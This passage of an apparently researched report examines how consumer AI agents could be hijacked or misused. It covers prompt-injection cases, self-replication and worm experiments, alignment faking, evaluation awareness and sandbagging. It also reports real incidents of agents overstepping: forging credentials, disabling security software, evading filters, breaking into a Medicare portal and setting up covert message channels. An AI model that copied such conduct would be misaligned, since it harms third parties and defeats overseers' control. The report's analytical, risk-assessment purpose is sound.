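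Vendors can also add protection around the model. Anthropic checks incoming material for hidden instructions in many of its products. In Claude Code, its programming agent, a second filter can block dangerous actions the model tries to take, so an attack has to get past both. The Gray Swan results for Claude don't include protections designed specifically for prompt injection, so the finished products should do better than those results. A vendor that discovers a new attack can block it for every customer the same day, while the owner of a self-hosted agent has to hear about the attack before blocking it.

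A sandbox helps less with a hosted agent than the AgentWorm results might suggest. It reduces the damage a hijacked agent can do outside the sandbox, but much of what a hijacker would want from a consumer agent is inside. ChatGPT Work's remote browser, for example, is separate from the owner's files, but the traveller's airline login is in that browser.

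## Tests of what models can do and choose to do with access

People wrote the attacks in the hijacking experiments, which leaves open whether a model could run such a campaign by itself and whether it would start one unasked. Researchers measure capability, or what a model can do when told to, by instructing it to perform an action and counting how often it succeeds. To measure propensity, they give the model a different task during which it could perform the action, and count how often it does so without being told.

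A model that breaks into a server when told to might never do so otherwise. If a model behaves perfectly in a test, it might be well-meaning, incapable of misbehaving, or aware that it is being tested.

### Installing a copy on another server

The most direct test of capability comes from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of an AI model there, along with the software a model needs to act as an agent. The agents received no human help after that instruction. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered the agent's query.

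Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81% of the runs it did not refuse, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%, up from 0% for GPT-5. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single data-centre graphics processor, also succeeded in 33%.

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model instead, because their own weights are on their developers' servers, where the agents could not reach them.

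Leaving out refusals makes sense in a test of capability, but it raises some models' success rates. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs, and if those count as failures, its success rate drops to 15%. Refusals were also inconsistent. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of the time against the first server, never against the second, and 78% of the time in the third round.

Air and colleagues recorded how far each run got. The table covers runs without a refusal.

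| Model | Runs | Gained full control of the server | Installed a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |

Opus 4 already gained full control of the server every time. The improvement since then has been in the later steps, copying the model across and getting it to run. An intruder that only wants data stored on a machine, such as an agent's access tokens, doesn't need those steps.

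In a separate demonstration, the researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first. It broke into the second machine, copied itself there and started the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine. The chain reached the fourth machine in 2 hours 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it.

In repeated trials with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, copying worked 19% of the time from the original machine, 9% from a first copy and 6% from a second. The servers had different weaknesses, so the falling rates don't necessarily mean that later copies were less capable. At those rates, the model would need about five to seventeen suitable servers within reach to produce one more copy on average.

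The experiment provided suitable servers. Each had a single, simple weakness and none of the usual protections, such as software that detects intruders. Each also kept its login details where the web application could reach them, which real servers rarely do. The instruction named the target, so the agent didn't have to find one. A suitable server needed powerful graphics processors and, for the larger model, about 119 GB of free storage. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding machines with the right processors that are reachable and easy to break into.

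But the models they tested are no longer the strongest. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic's new model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws in the company's own test. Finding flaws in code is a large part of breaking into a defended server, but not all of it.

### What a consumer's device is worth to a model

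Most people's devices could not run a copy of these models. Qwen3.6-27B ran on a processor with 80 GB of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop or phone has. Air and colleagues expect the smaller models to fit on the best consumer graphics cards, so a high-end gaming computer might be able to run one. The $5 rented servers on which many people try out OpenClaw could not. Taking over a hosted agent would not provide any of its owner's hardware, because the agent runs elsewhere.

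An agent's permissions and its hardware would therefore be useful to a rogue model for different purposes. A model looking for somewhere to run would want a company's graphics processors and would gain almost nothing from the traveller's laptop. The traveller's agent would be useful if the model wanted to read private mail or write to people from an address they trust, which a rack of processors wouldn't let it do. Researchers can therefore learn little from counts of exposed agents about how many copies of a rogue model could run worldwide, or from replication experiments about how many mailboxes it could reach.

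Air and colleagues put the rent for one suitable processor at $1 to $2 an hour, so an agent with permission to pay could in principle rent one if its owner doesn't have one. A month's rent is about $700 to $1,500, so a hard spending cap like Google's would end the rental fairly quickly.

### A worm that adapts to its victims

A model also doesn't have to run on every machine it controls. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a prototype worm that installs an open-weight model on machines with a graphics processor. On weaker devices, it installs only a small program that sends queries to one of the machines with a model. This is probably the prototype virus that Clark wrote about in August.

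An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so owners can stop it by fixing the flaws it uses. This worm examines each machine and works out an attack for it. If the attack fails, it can try something else.

Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. They had planted common weaknesses in the machines. Each run lasted seven days without human direction. On average, the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. The paper also states that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure appears to be the share of identified weaknesses that it exploited. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

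The worm also exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended, by reading the published warnings. This ability increases the risk for anyone slow to install updates. Security debt means known weaknesses that people leave unfixed because fixing them would take time or money or be inconvenient. It has often been survivable because attackers had to put effort into exploiting each weakness. A worm like this could do that work automatically, at no extra cost to whoever released it, because it runs on its victims' computers.

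The researchers chose the weaknesses and put them within the worm's reach, so the 62% result is not a good guide to how much of the internet a worm would take over in a week. They also wrote elaborate software to make up for the model's poor memory and patchy knowledge, so the result depends as much on that software as on the model. But they deliberately left out anything that would hide the worm and used a model that fits on a single processor, restrictions a hostile developer would not face.

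A device too weak to host a model can still carry out instructions from one running elsewhere, which is the point that matters most for consumer agents. If a worm of this kind reached a machine running OpenClaw, it could steal the owner's access tokens. However, neither experiment included consumer agents, and the vendors of hosted agents have far better defences than the test network.

The agents in the Palisade study broke into servers because the researchers instructed them to, and the worm spread because its makers had built it to spread.

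### Whether models replicate unasked

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers both what models can do and what they choose to do. The Institute tested models on 11 RepliBench tasks that cover separate steps of replication, such as buying computing power from a cloud company. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time.

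A model that scores 60% on the separate steps of replication may have a much lower chance of completing them all. The tests covered four stages: obtaining the weights, finding computing power, installing itself there and continuing to run. If the stages were independent and a model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The AI Security Institute also found that models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves and to stay in place. It judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Opus 4.6's later success at installing a copy suggests that one of those difficulties has shrunk, though Palisade's servers were easy ones.

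The AI Security Institute found no evidence that models had spontaneously tried to replicate. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, went further and stated that no model in the tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour".

That broader claim no longer held by 2026, when the AI Security Institute published results from an automated monitor that looked for cheating in its tests. The Institute warned that the monitor probably missed some cases. In one case it found, the Institute had accidentally set an impossible hacking exercise, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the Institute's testing systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in another of the Institute's exercises, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions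 that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

In both cases, the model used methods nobody had approved to pursue the exercise it had been given. Neither result shows a model copying itself for its own reasons, so the Institute's finding about replication still holds. But that finding no longer supports the broader reassurance that models do nothing harmful unless asked.

The word "spontaneous" is also an important qualifier. Air and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models tried to copy themselves after researchers gave them a reason. In one, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. In another, over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to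 a group of computers and were under pressure to keep a service running.

These pressures were artificial, and the researchers were looking for the behaviour. But a widely used model will encounter many situations, including some its developer never thought of. If a particular situation reliably triggers replication, it matters less that the behaviour never appears otherwise.

### When a task meets an obstacle

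A consumer agent is much more likely to be denied access to something than to face a threat to its existence. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, by the AI security company Irregular, tested what agents do when they are denied access. Irregular built the network of a fictional business and gave agents three office jobs, with instructions that didn't mention hacking or security.

In the first job, a lead agent told a second agent to fetch a document, but the second agent didn't have access. The lead agent wouldn't accept this as a reason to stop, and the second agent then forged an administrator's login and got the document. In the second job, an agent had to download a file, but the computer's security software blocked it because it was malware. The agent found an administrator's password in another file, used it to turn off the security software and completed the download.

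In the third job, two agents wrote social media posts, and a user asked for one that contained secret credentials. One agent objected, but the other persuaded it by claiming that management had approved. When a filter blocked the post, they disguised the password so that the filter missed it.

Irregular presents these as attacks that nobody asked for. That is reasonable for the first two, but in the third a malicious user did ask for the leak, and the agents only chose how to carry it out. The instructions also contained encouragement that developers commonly use, such as telling an agent that a task is urgent or to find a way past errors. Irregular names this encouragement as one cause, along with broad freedom to run commands, the obstacles and pressure between agents. It says only that the behaviour occurred in "a meaningful fraction of runs", so the experiments show that it happens but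 not how often.

These agents all overstepped to finish their assigned tasks, not to gain access to mailboxes for their own purposes. Still, a consumer agent has more opportunities to overstep in this way than an office agent with a narrow role. Suppose the traveller's agent can't log in to the airline's website but notices a password in an old email. It might simply use the password, and the traveller might be pleased to get the flight. If developers reward agents for results like this, agents could learn to use any credential they can reach.

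Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios. Pogorelec reports that by November the rate was 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent model.

This is a large improvement, and it came while the models were getting better at finding software flaws, so models can become more capable without becoming more likely to misbehave. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations, but the result also applies to Fable 5.2, a public version of the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

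The 3.1% was measured in a weakened sandbox, which offers temptations that most errands don't, so it doesn't estimate how often an agent would misuse a password in ordinary work. But an agent that handles thousands of errands will meet some temptations, and even a low rate of misuse could add up to many incidents across a popular product.

A comparison of models from several developers also suggests that capability is a poor guide to behaviour. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and skill at evading monitoring. They multiplied the three scores because they reasoned that a model lacking any one of them poses little danger. They then ran 400 simulated cases and counted how often each model completed a harmful objective undetected by a weaker model that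 reviewed its actions.

The combined score correlated strongly with the failure rate (0.84). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but GPT-5.2 failed less often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a difference in how well the two models evaded monitoring. Some Qwen models scored higher on misaligned motives when they reasoned at length before answering.

With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.95. The same researchers also built the simulated cases from the traits they had scored, so some agreement is unsurprising. The study supports the claim that equally capable models behave differently more strongly than the claim that anyone can predict a real loss of control.

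### When the model suspects a test

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model recognises the test, as Bengio and colleagues warned. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to review transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour. It found that in 43% of them, the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice (cheema 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for the older Opus 5. The essay's main criticism is that Anthropic says little about how suspecting a test changed the model's behaviour, including whether the behaviour got better or worse.

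A rough calculation shows how much suspicion could have lowered Mythos 5.2's misuse rate. If the model was suspicious in 43% of the sandbox scenarios, and suspicion always stopped it from using outside credentials, then all the misuse would have come from the other 57%. The rate in those scenarios would be 5.4% instead of 3.1%, still far below Mythos 5's 39%. Suspicion could explain the whole improvement only if it had restrained Mythos 5.2 in about 92% of scenarios and had no such effect on Mythos 5.

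So the improvement is probably at least partly real. But the calculation takes the 43% from a different set of tests, and the true share in the sandbox could be higher. Tools that read a model's internal activity may also miss some of its suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

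A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is, because it may see no harm in attacking people it thinks are fictional. Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of the AI Security Institute's exercises. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often concluded, through faulty reasoning, that its targets were simulated.

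Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model frequently attacked even when, asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This weakens the excuse that it attacked because it thought it was in a simulation. They saw similar results with other companies' models. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested deserves less weight, because the model may have a reason to behave well that it won't have later.

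Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this investigation too. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether better training or a greater awareness of being tested caused the improvement. In its September system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic had already raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. However, its August risk report rated such harm as less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from use inside the company.

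Capability tests have a similar weakness, because a model could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Security Institute found that some models can sandbag when told to. It also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for models that planned to sandbag unprompted. It found none, although a few models had noticed the test and acted differently. The search relied on the models' written reasoning, so it would have missed a model that didn't write down its plan.

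These limits matter most when a vendor tests a new model for its hosted agent. The tests will probably catch a careless model, like the ones that took passwords in Irregular's experiments. But a model that was seeking access and recognized the test would have a strong reason to leave the passwords alone until after its release.

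## Cases in which criminals took over or misused agents

A misaligned model trying to hijack agents would be competing with criminals. Criminals have long wanted access to other people's accounts, and consumer agents have given them a new way to get it since early 2026. If hijacking these agents in large numbers were already easy and profitable, some criminals would probably be doing it. Five cases from 2026 provide some evidence about whether they are.

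| Case | Who acted | Known effect | Part the agents played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook, January | Security researchers; no known criminal | Exposed tokens for 1.5 million agents | Possible targets |
| Cline, February | An unidentified attacker | About 4,000 downloads of an altered program | One hijacked, another installed without consent |
| Add-ons for agents, during the year | Various criminals | Number of victims unknown | Targets |
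| Gemini CLI, July | A Russian hacker | A small botnet | Tool |
| "Skynet" mode, reported in October | Unidentified operators | No confirmed victims | Tool |

The best-documented harm in these cases is the theft of computing power and credentials from companies. There is little evidence yet that criminals have used the email or payment permissions people have given consumer agents.

### Moltbook's open database

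Moltbook, a discussion site where agents post to each other, left its database open to anyone on the internet. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, had said publicly that an AI wrote all the site's code. Researchers at the security company Wiz found the mistake within minutes of looking and contacted the site on 31 January, according to the company's *Hacking Moltbook*. Jamieson O'Reilly, who had also found exposed OpenClaw control panels, discovered it independently. Moltbook finished fixing the problem, in four rounds, about three hours after the first message.

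Besides the agents' tokens, the database held 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of the conversations contained keys for other services, including OpenAI's.

Sources give different figures for the number of people affected. Wiz reports 35,000 email addresses, LexisNexis' *‘Moltbook’ social media site for AI agents had big security hole* reports the addresses of more than 6,000 owners, and OECD's *Moltbook AI Social Network Hit by Major Security Breach and Scams* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports 25,000 accounts. The first two figures may be compatible. Wiz found records of 17,000 owners, plus 29,631 email addresses on a sign-up list for a future product. If only about 6,000 owners had an email address on file, the two groups would total about 35,600 addresses. Most of the addresses would then belong to people on the sign-up list, and the 17,000 owners,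 with about 88 agents each, would be the better measure of the site's size.

A Moltbook token let its holder post as the agent it belonged to, but it didn't give access to the owner's email. The greater danger was that a stranger could edit existing posts. Wiz confirmed this by changing a post itself, after the first fix had blocked access to the most sensitive data. Thousands of agents were reading the site, so one altered post could have delivered a prompt injection to many of them.

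Of these cases, Moltbook came closest to offering an opportunity for mass hijacking, which would have required almost no skill. Wiz mentions no criminal use of the mistake. Criminals had little time to find it because the site was only days old, but someone could have used it without leaving obvious traces.

It is also unclear what a hijacker would have gained. Gal Nagli of Wiz, quoted in Fortune (2026), concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". An owner who registers dozens of agents to fill a website has no reason to connect each one to a mailbox. Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* reports that a researcher who joined the site posing as an agent found mostly spam and scams. So agents on Moltbook were reading hostile text from strangers regardless of the open database.

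### The Cline attack

Cline is an AI assistant for programmers. Its developers used another agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort problem reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and its title wasn't properly checked for hostile instructions before the agent read it.

According to Krebs on Security, which cites the security firm grith.ai, an attacker filed a report on 28 January with a title that looked like a note about performance but included an instruction for the agent to install some software. The agent installed it, and the attacker then exploited several more weaknesses and obtained the token that Cline used to publish new versions.

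Someone used that token on 17 February to publish an altered version of Cline. For the next eight hours, anyone who installed this version or updated to it also got OpenClaw without being asked. There were about 4,000 downloads, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, credits the researcher Adnan Khan with first reporting the altered version. Cline's developers published a corrected version the same morning and revoked the token. They also removed the agent that had been reading the reports, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*.

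Fewer than 4,000 machines may have been affected, because one programmer can download a program several times and automated systems download programs too. The harm is also uncertain. Krebs on Security describes thousands of systems with a rogue copy of OpenClaw that had full access to the machine, while the official notice, GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), calls OpenClaw "non-malicious" and states that the attacker changed nothing else in Cline. Most of the unwanted copies probably did nothing, because a newly installed OpenClaw has no connected mailbox and usually no model until its user supplies a key for one.

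One LWN reader asked why the attacker chose OpenClaw. The attack could have been a prank, a trial run, or an attempt to leave something on the machines for later use. The last of these would be pre-positioned access in the strict sense.

Consumer agents' permissions added nothing to this attack. An attacker with the same publishing token could have distributed an ordinary password stealer, which would almost certainly have done more damage. The permissions that mattered belonged to a company's agent, which was meant to sort reports but gave an outsider a way towards the publishing system. Still, this was a successful prompt injection against an agent in real use, and it eventually affected people who had never dealt with that agent. The first step required only posting a sentence on a public website, but the later steps required hacking skill.

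### Malicious add-ons

Krebs on Security reports that the researcher O'Reilly showed in an experiment how easily somebody could spread a harmful add-on through ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. MITRE's grading of malicious add-ons implies that real attacks have happened too. The problem extends beyond ClawHub. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that in July the antivirus company ESET identified a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets.

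A rise in the number of malicious add-ons doesn't show how many people installed them or what those people lost. Some may have had no users except the researchers who found them, and a "suspicious" add-on may just be badly written. Because there is no named attacker, count of victims or clear ending, the rise in malicious add-ons is better described as a type of attack than as a case.

Consumer agents' permissions could matter a great deal to criminals. A malicious program on someone's computer can already steal saved passwords and cookies without an agent, but a malicious add-on can also direct the agent to send mail or move files through connections its owner has approved. Add-ons were the most successful route in the AgentWorm experiment. They are therefore the most plausible way for criminals to take over consumer agents today, though the public evidence about them is thin.

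### Agents as burglars' tools

Gemini CLI is a Google agent that programmers control by typing commands. A Russian hacker used it to build a small botnet, according to *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The hacker claimed to be an authorised security tester, and the agent accepted this. Providers can't easily guard against this kind of lie, since real testers make the same requests.

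The agent in this case was the hacker's tool. Nobody hijacked it, and it had no need for a victim's mail or payment permissions.

In a larger case from February, Amazon described a Russian-speaking hacker who used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate security devices in at least 55 countries over five weeks, Krebs on Security reports. The hacker had limited technical ability and used one AI service to plan the attacks and write the tools, and a second for help moving further into a victim's network.

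The hacker got in where owners had left a management page open to the internet with a weak password and no second login step. The hacker usually gave up on better-defended targets and moved to easier ones. Amazon concluded that AI had made the hacker faster and able to attack more targets, but not more skilled.

The campaign depended on security weaknesses that had been left unfixed. Self-hosted agents with open control panels and weak passwords have similar weaknesses, so they would be natural targets for a criminal or a model using the same methods.

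### Other people's models

In October, the security company Symantec reported that it had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model. In the summer, an attack tool connected to the decoy and sent it the tool's complete instructions. Markovic (2026) explains in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that the tool was built to search for models that their owners had left open to the internet. It would then use the captured model to plan break-ins, steal credentials and install software that mines cryptocurrency, and the model's owner would pay for the computing.

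The instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval and described about 74 tools. Under one setting, called "Skynet" after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, the model was supposed to keep finding and infecting new targets on its own. Symantec's researchers found nothing new in the individual techniques, but thought combining them in one agent would let less skilled criminals run broad campaigns (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*).

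This was a captured plan, and nobody has shown that it worked. The decoy sent a standard reply and ran none of the tools. Antipov (2026), in *Нейросети начали сбиваться в банды и взламывать все подряд*, reports that a Symantec spokeswoman said the company had not confirmed any takeover of a real server. The captured request included a record of three earlier checks on a practice target, none of which had found a weakness. That would fit a tool still in testing, though Antipov suggests the record may have been included to encourage the model to continue.

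A day later, the decoy received a script for installing mining software, apparently aimed at servers that handle video from cameras. The script came from a different internet address, so linking it to the same operators requires some inference. Symantec's decoy logged more than 127,000 requests, but that figure covers everyone who contacted it, and most were only looking for open AI services or trying stolen keys.

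Some coverage went well beyond this evidence. The summary of *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) states that the agent "is recruiting other agents". Antipov's headline says that AI systems have begun forming gangs and hacking everything without human help, though the article itself is much more careful. The tool mainly targeted models, for their computing power. It also targeted servers that connect models to tools and private data, which are closer to what a consumer agent has.

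Criminals steal AI computing power. In November, Google warned of fraudulent charges of up to $1 million at some organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). Techzine describes a criminal marketplace, active in January, that sold access to hijacked AI systems. Microsoft (2026) reported break-ins at several kinds of server that companies use to run AI. In one break-in, the intruder altered the software to capture any keys for AI services that the company entered later.

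Exposed systems attract this attention quickly. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes another decoy AI server, which received more than 113,000 requests in a month. About 23% were attempts to find AI models and agents to exploit. In the final week, attackers made 175 active attempts to hijack the model, or 25 a day.

These thieves want processors and paid accounts, and a traveller's agent has little of either. A smaller incident in August is more relevant to consumer agents. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* reports that somebody added a researcher's decoy model to a service offering "free" AI models. A real programming agent connected to the decoy and sent it its session history, output from its owner's files and a list of the tools it could use.

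The decoy gave the agent no orders, but a criminal running the same server could have. An agent is designed to do what its model decides, so the criminal would not have needed a prompt injection or a break-in. This would be a criminal use of the replacement route, in which a new model inherits an agent's existing permissions. Anyone who connects a self-hosted agent to a cheap model from an unknown supplier takes the same risk. Unlike ordinary malware, the agent is already on the victim's computer, because the owner installed it and gave it access. There was only one such session, with no known harm, so the incident shows that the route exists but not that criminals use it.

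### How far to trust these reports

Most of this evidence comes from security companies, which sell protection against the dangers they describe. SafeDep recommends its own product in its account of the Cline attack, and Wiz ends its report on Moltbook by offering a demonstration of its software. But these companies are also among the few organisations that can see these attacks, so ignoring their reports would leave very little evidence.

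Their findings are most convincing when someone with different interests confirms them. Cline's developers had an interest in playing down the attack, yet they confirmed in their notice that an unauthorised person published the altered version and that it installed OpenClaw. O'Reilly's independent discovery supports Wiz's account of Moltbook. The "Skynet" case depends on what one company's decoy recorded.

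Companies' choice of words can also make a risk sound like an attack. *The Rise of OpenClaw*, an opinion piece on Symantec's website, says OpenClaw "casts an ominous shadow" and links it to an earlier prediction of an "AI-Enabled Zero-Day Apocalypse Cannon". Criminals can misuse OpenClaw, but its popularity isn't evidence that they have.

Investigators often have to infer that an AI was involved. *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (2026), a Symantec report, describes attackers who first typed commands with spelling mistakes, while security software blocked their programs. The next day, they sent long, error-free scripts for almost two hours, some with comments that read like a model's reasoning. AI is a sensible explanation, although a person could have prepared the scripts in advance. Since May, Symantec has investigated dozens of attacks that it considers AI-assisted,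 most of them in September. Part of that increase could come from investigators learning what to look for.

The security company Sysdig similarly inferred that an AI ran a ransomware attack it calls JADEPUFFER, in which the attacker damaged a company's database and demanded money. Sysdig assessed it as the first documented case of an AI running such an operation from start to finish, according to Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER*. Its evidence included explanatory comments in throwaway code, which people rarely write but models add by default, according to Expert Insights' *Sysdig Uncovers First Known Agentic AI Run Ransomware Campaign*. The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but much weaker evidence of who chose the victim or started the attack. This kind of evidence would not distinguish a misaligned model running a campaign for its own purposes from a model running one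 for a criminal.

Undetected cases are the hardest problem. A decoy attracts people who search the whole internet for open systems, but it can't catch someone who sends a hostile email to one person's agent. Even companies often lack the records needed to trace an attack. Darktrace found a company's AI server mining cryptocurrency, but without logs from the machine it couldn't confirm how the mining program had been started. Most consumers keep no such logs and have nobody to read them. If a hijacked agent sends a payment through its usual connection, the owner may think the agent made a mistake, or may not notice the payment.

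The shortage of confirmed cases is weak evidence that criminals have left consumer agents alone. It is stronger evidence that no very large theft has happened, since banks would notice thousands of customers reporting the same kind of fraud. Criminals usually have to spend or sell what they steal, which gives investigators evidence to trace. A hijacker that took over agents and then waited would leave much less evidence.

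## Cases in which AI agents exceeded their instructions

An agent can also misuse its access while working for its owner or developer, with no criminal involved. In 2026, agents did this in ordinary consumer use, in training and in tests. In one respect, these cases matter more to the takeover argument than the criminal ones, because the model itself chose the harmful step.

### A gym class and a blog post

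An Australian man named Andrew asked an OpenClaw agent to book gym classes. The agent found a flaw that let it book weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. According to Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild*, the agent answered that it had already removed another customer from the list to test whether it could.

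Andrew asked the agent to undo this, but it couldn't, and the other customer would have had to rejoin at the back of the queue. Cyber Daily reports that the agent apologised and promised to try such actions as a dry run in future. That promise would affect later sessions only if the agent saved it somewhere it would read again.

The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude, according to AUSCERT (2026), an Australian cybersecurity organisation, which says the case is believed to be the country's first known autonomous AI cyberattack. That label overstates the harm, which was a lost place in a queue. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) cited the case as an example of goal misalignment and unintended behaviour because the user had not explicitly approved the removal.

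The gym's software didn't check whose place a customer was cancelling. When Andrew gave the agent permission to book his classes, he had no way of knowing that it could also cancel other people's places. A security weakness in any service can similarly let an agent do more than its user intended.

The other consumer case involved no security flaw. In February, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software matplotlib, rejected a code change from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent researched Shambaugh online and published an article accusing him of prejudice and of fearing competition. Some of the article's details were false.

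12 Grams of Carbon's *Tech Things*, a blog post, quotes the owner's later explanation that they had told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software and write about the experience, and had not read the article before it appeared. A file describing the agent's personality contained instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down. The agent had edited this file, so it is unclear who wrote those lines. The owner also had an obvious reason to deny ordering the attack. If the explanation is true, the agent stayed within its technical permissions, because its owner had let it publish without review.

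### Research tasks that became break-ins

In June, an OpenAI agent on a test run was researching public spending on medicines in Australia, according to Sean Mitchell's *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (2026). The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get unpublished data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. This account of the breach comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

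The agent retrieved unpublished data, read parts of the portal's internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or credentials, or had kept a way to regain access.

The break-in happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and testing runs, and emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September. The agency's security staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, so the agency did not know for almost twelve weeks that an agent had been inside its system. OpenAI has apologised, and Australia now plans a regulator that would require AI companies to report such incidents quickly, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

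OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki earlier in the year. Nolan (2026) reported in September that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Independent researchers traced the same group of agents to text-sharing sites, where the agents had exchanged more than 100 messages while working on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa (Fortune, 2026). At Vanderbilt University, some of the agents' activity exposed a user's access key in a public log.

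A research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent called ROME began mining cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer during training, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. The agent did both without being prompted to. The activity set off security alarms, and the team restricted the agent further and changed its training.

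ROME mined cryptocurrency, which helps with very few tasks, so it looks more like an agent acquiring resources for itself than the agents in the other cases do. Its behavior also has the least complete public explanation. Axios reports no plan for the proceeds, and agents in training try many actions, some of them pointless.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The largest incident began with a hacking test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of text from a program by using one specified flaw. Some of the tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

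OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without the internet. But agents in earlier training runs had found that they could leave messages for one another in a system they used to install software. In the first message, on 12 May, an agent asked whether anyone had a missing file. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May, and a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the tests continued.

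On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff rebuilt the system, which erased the messages. The people leading the response did not know how significant the messages were. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board.

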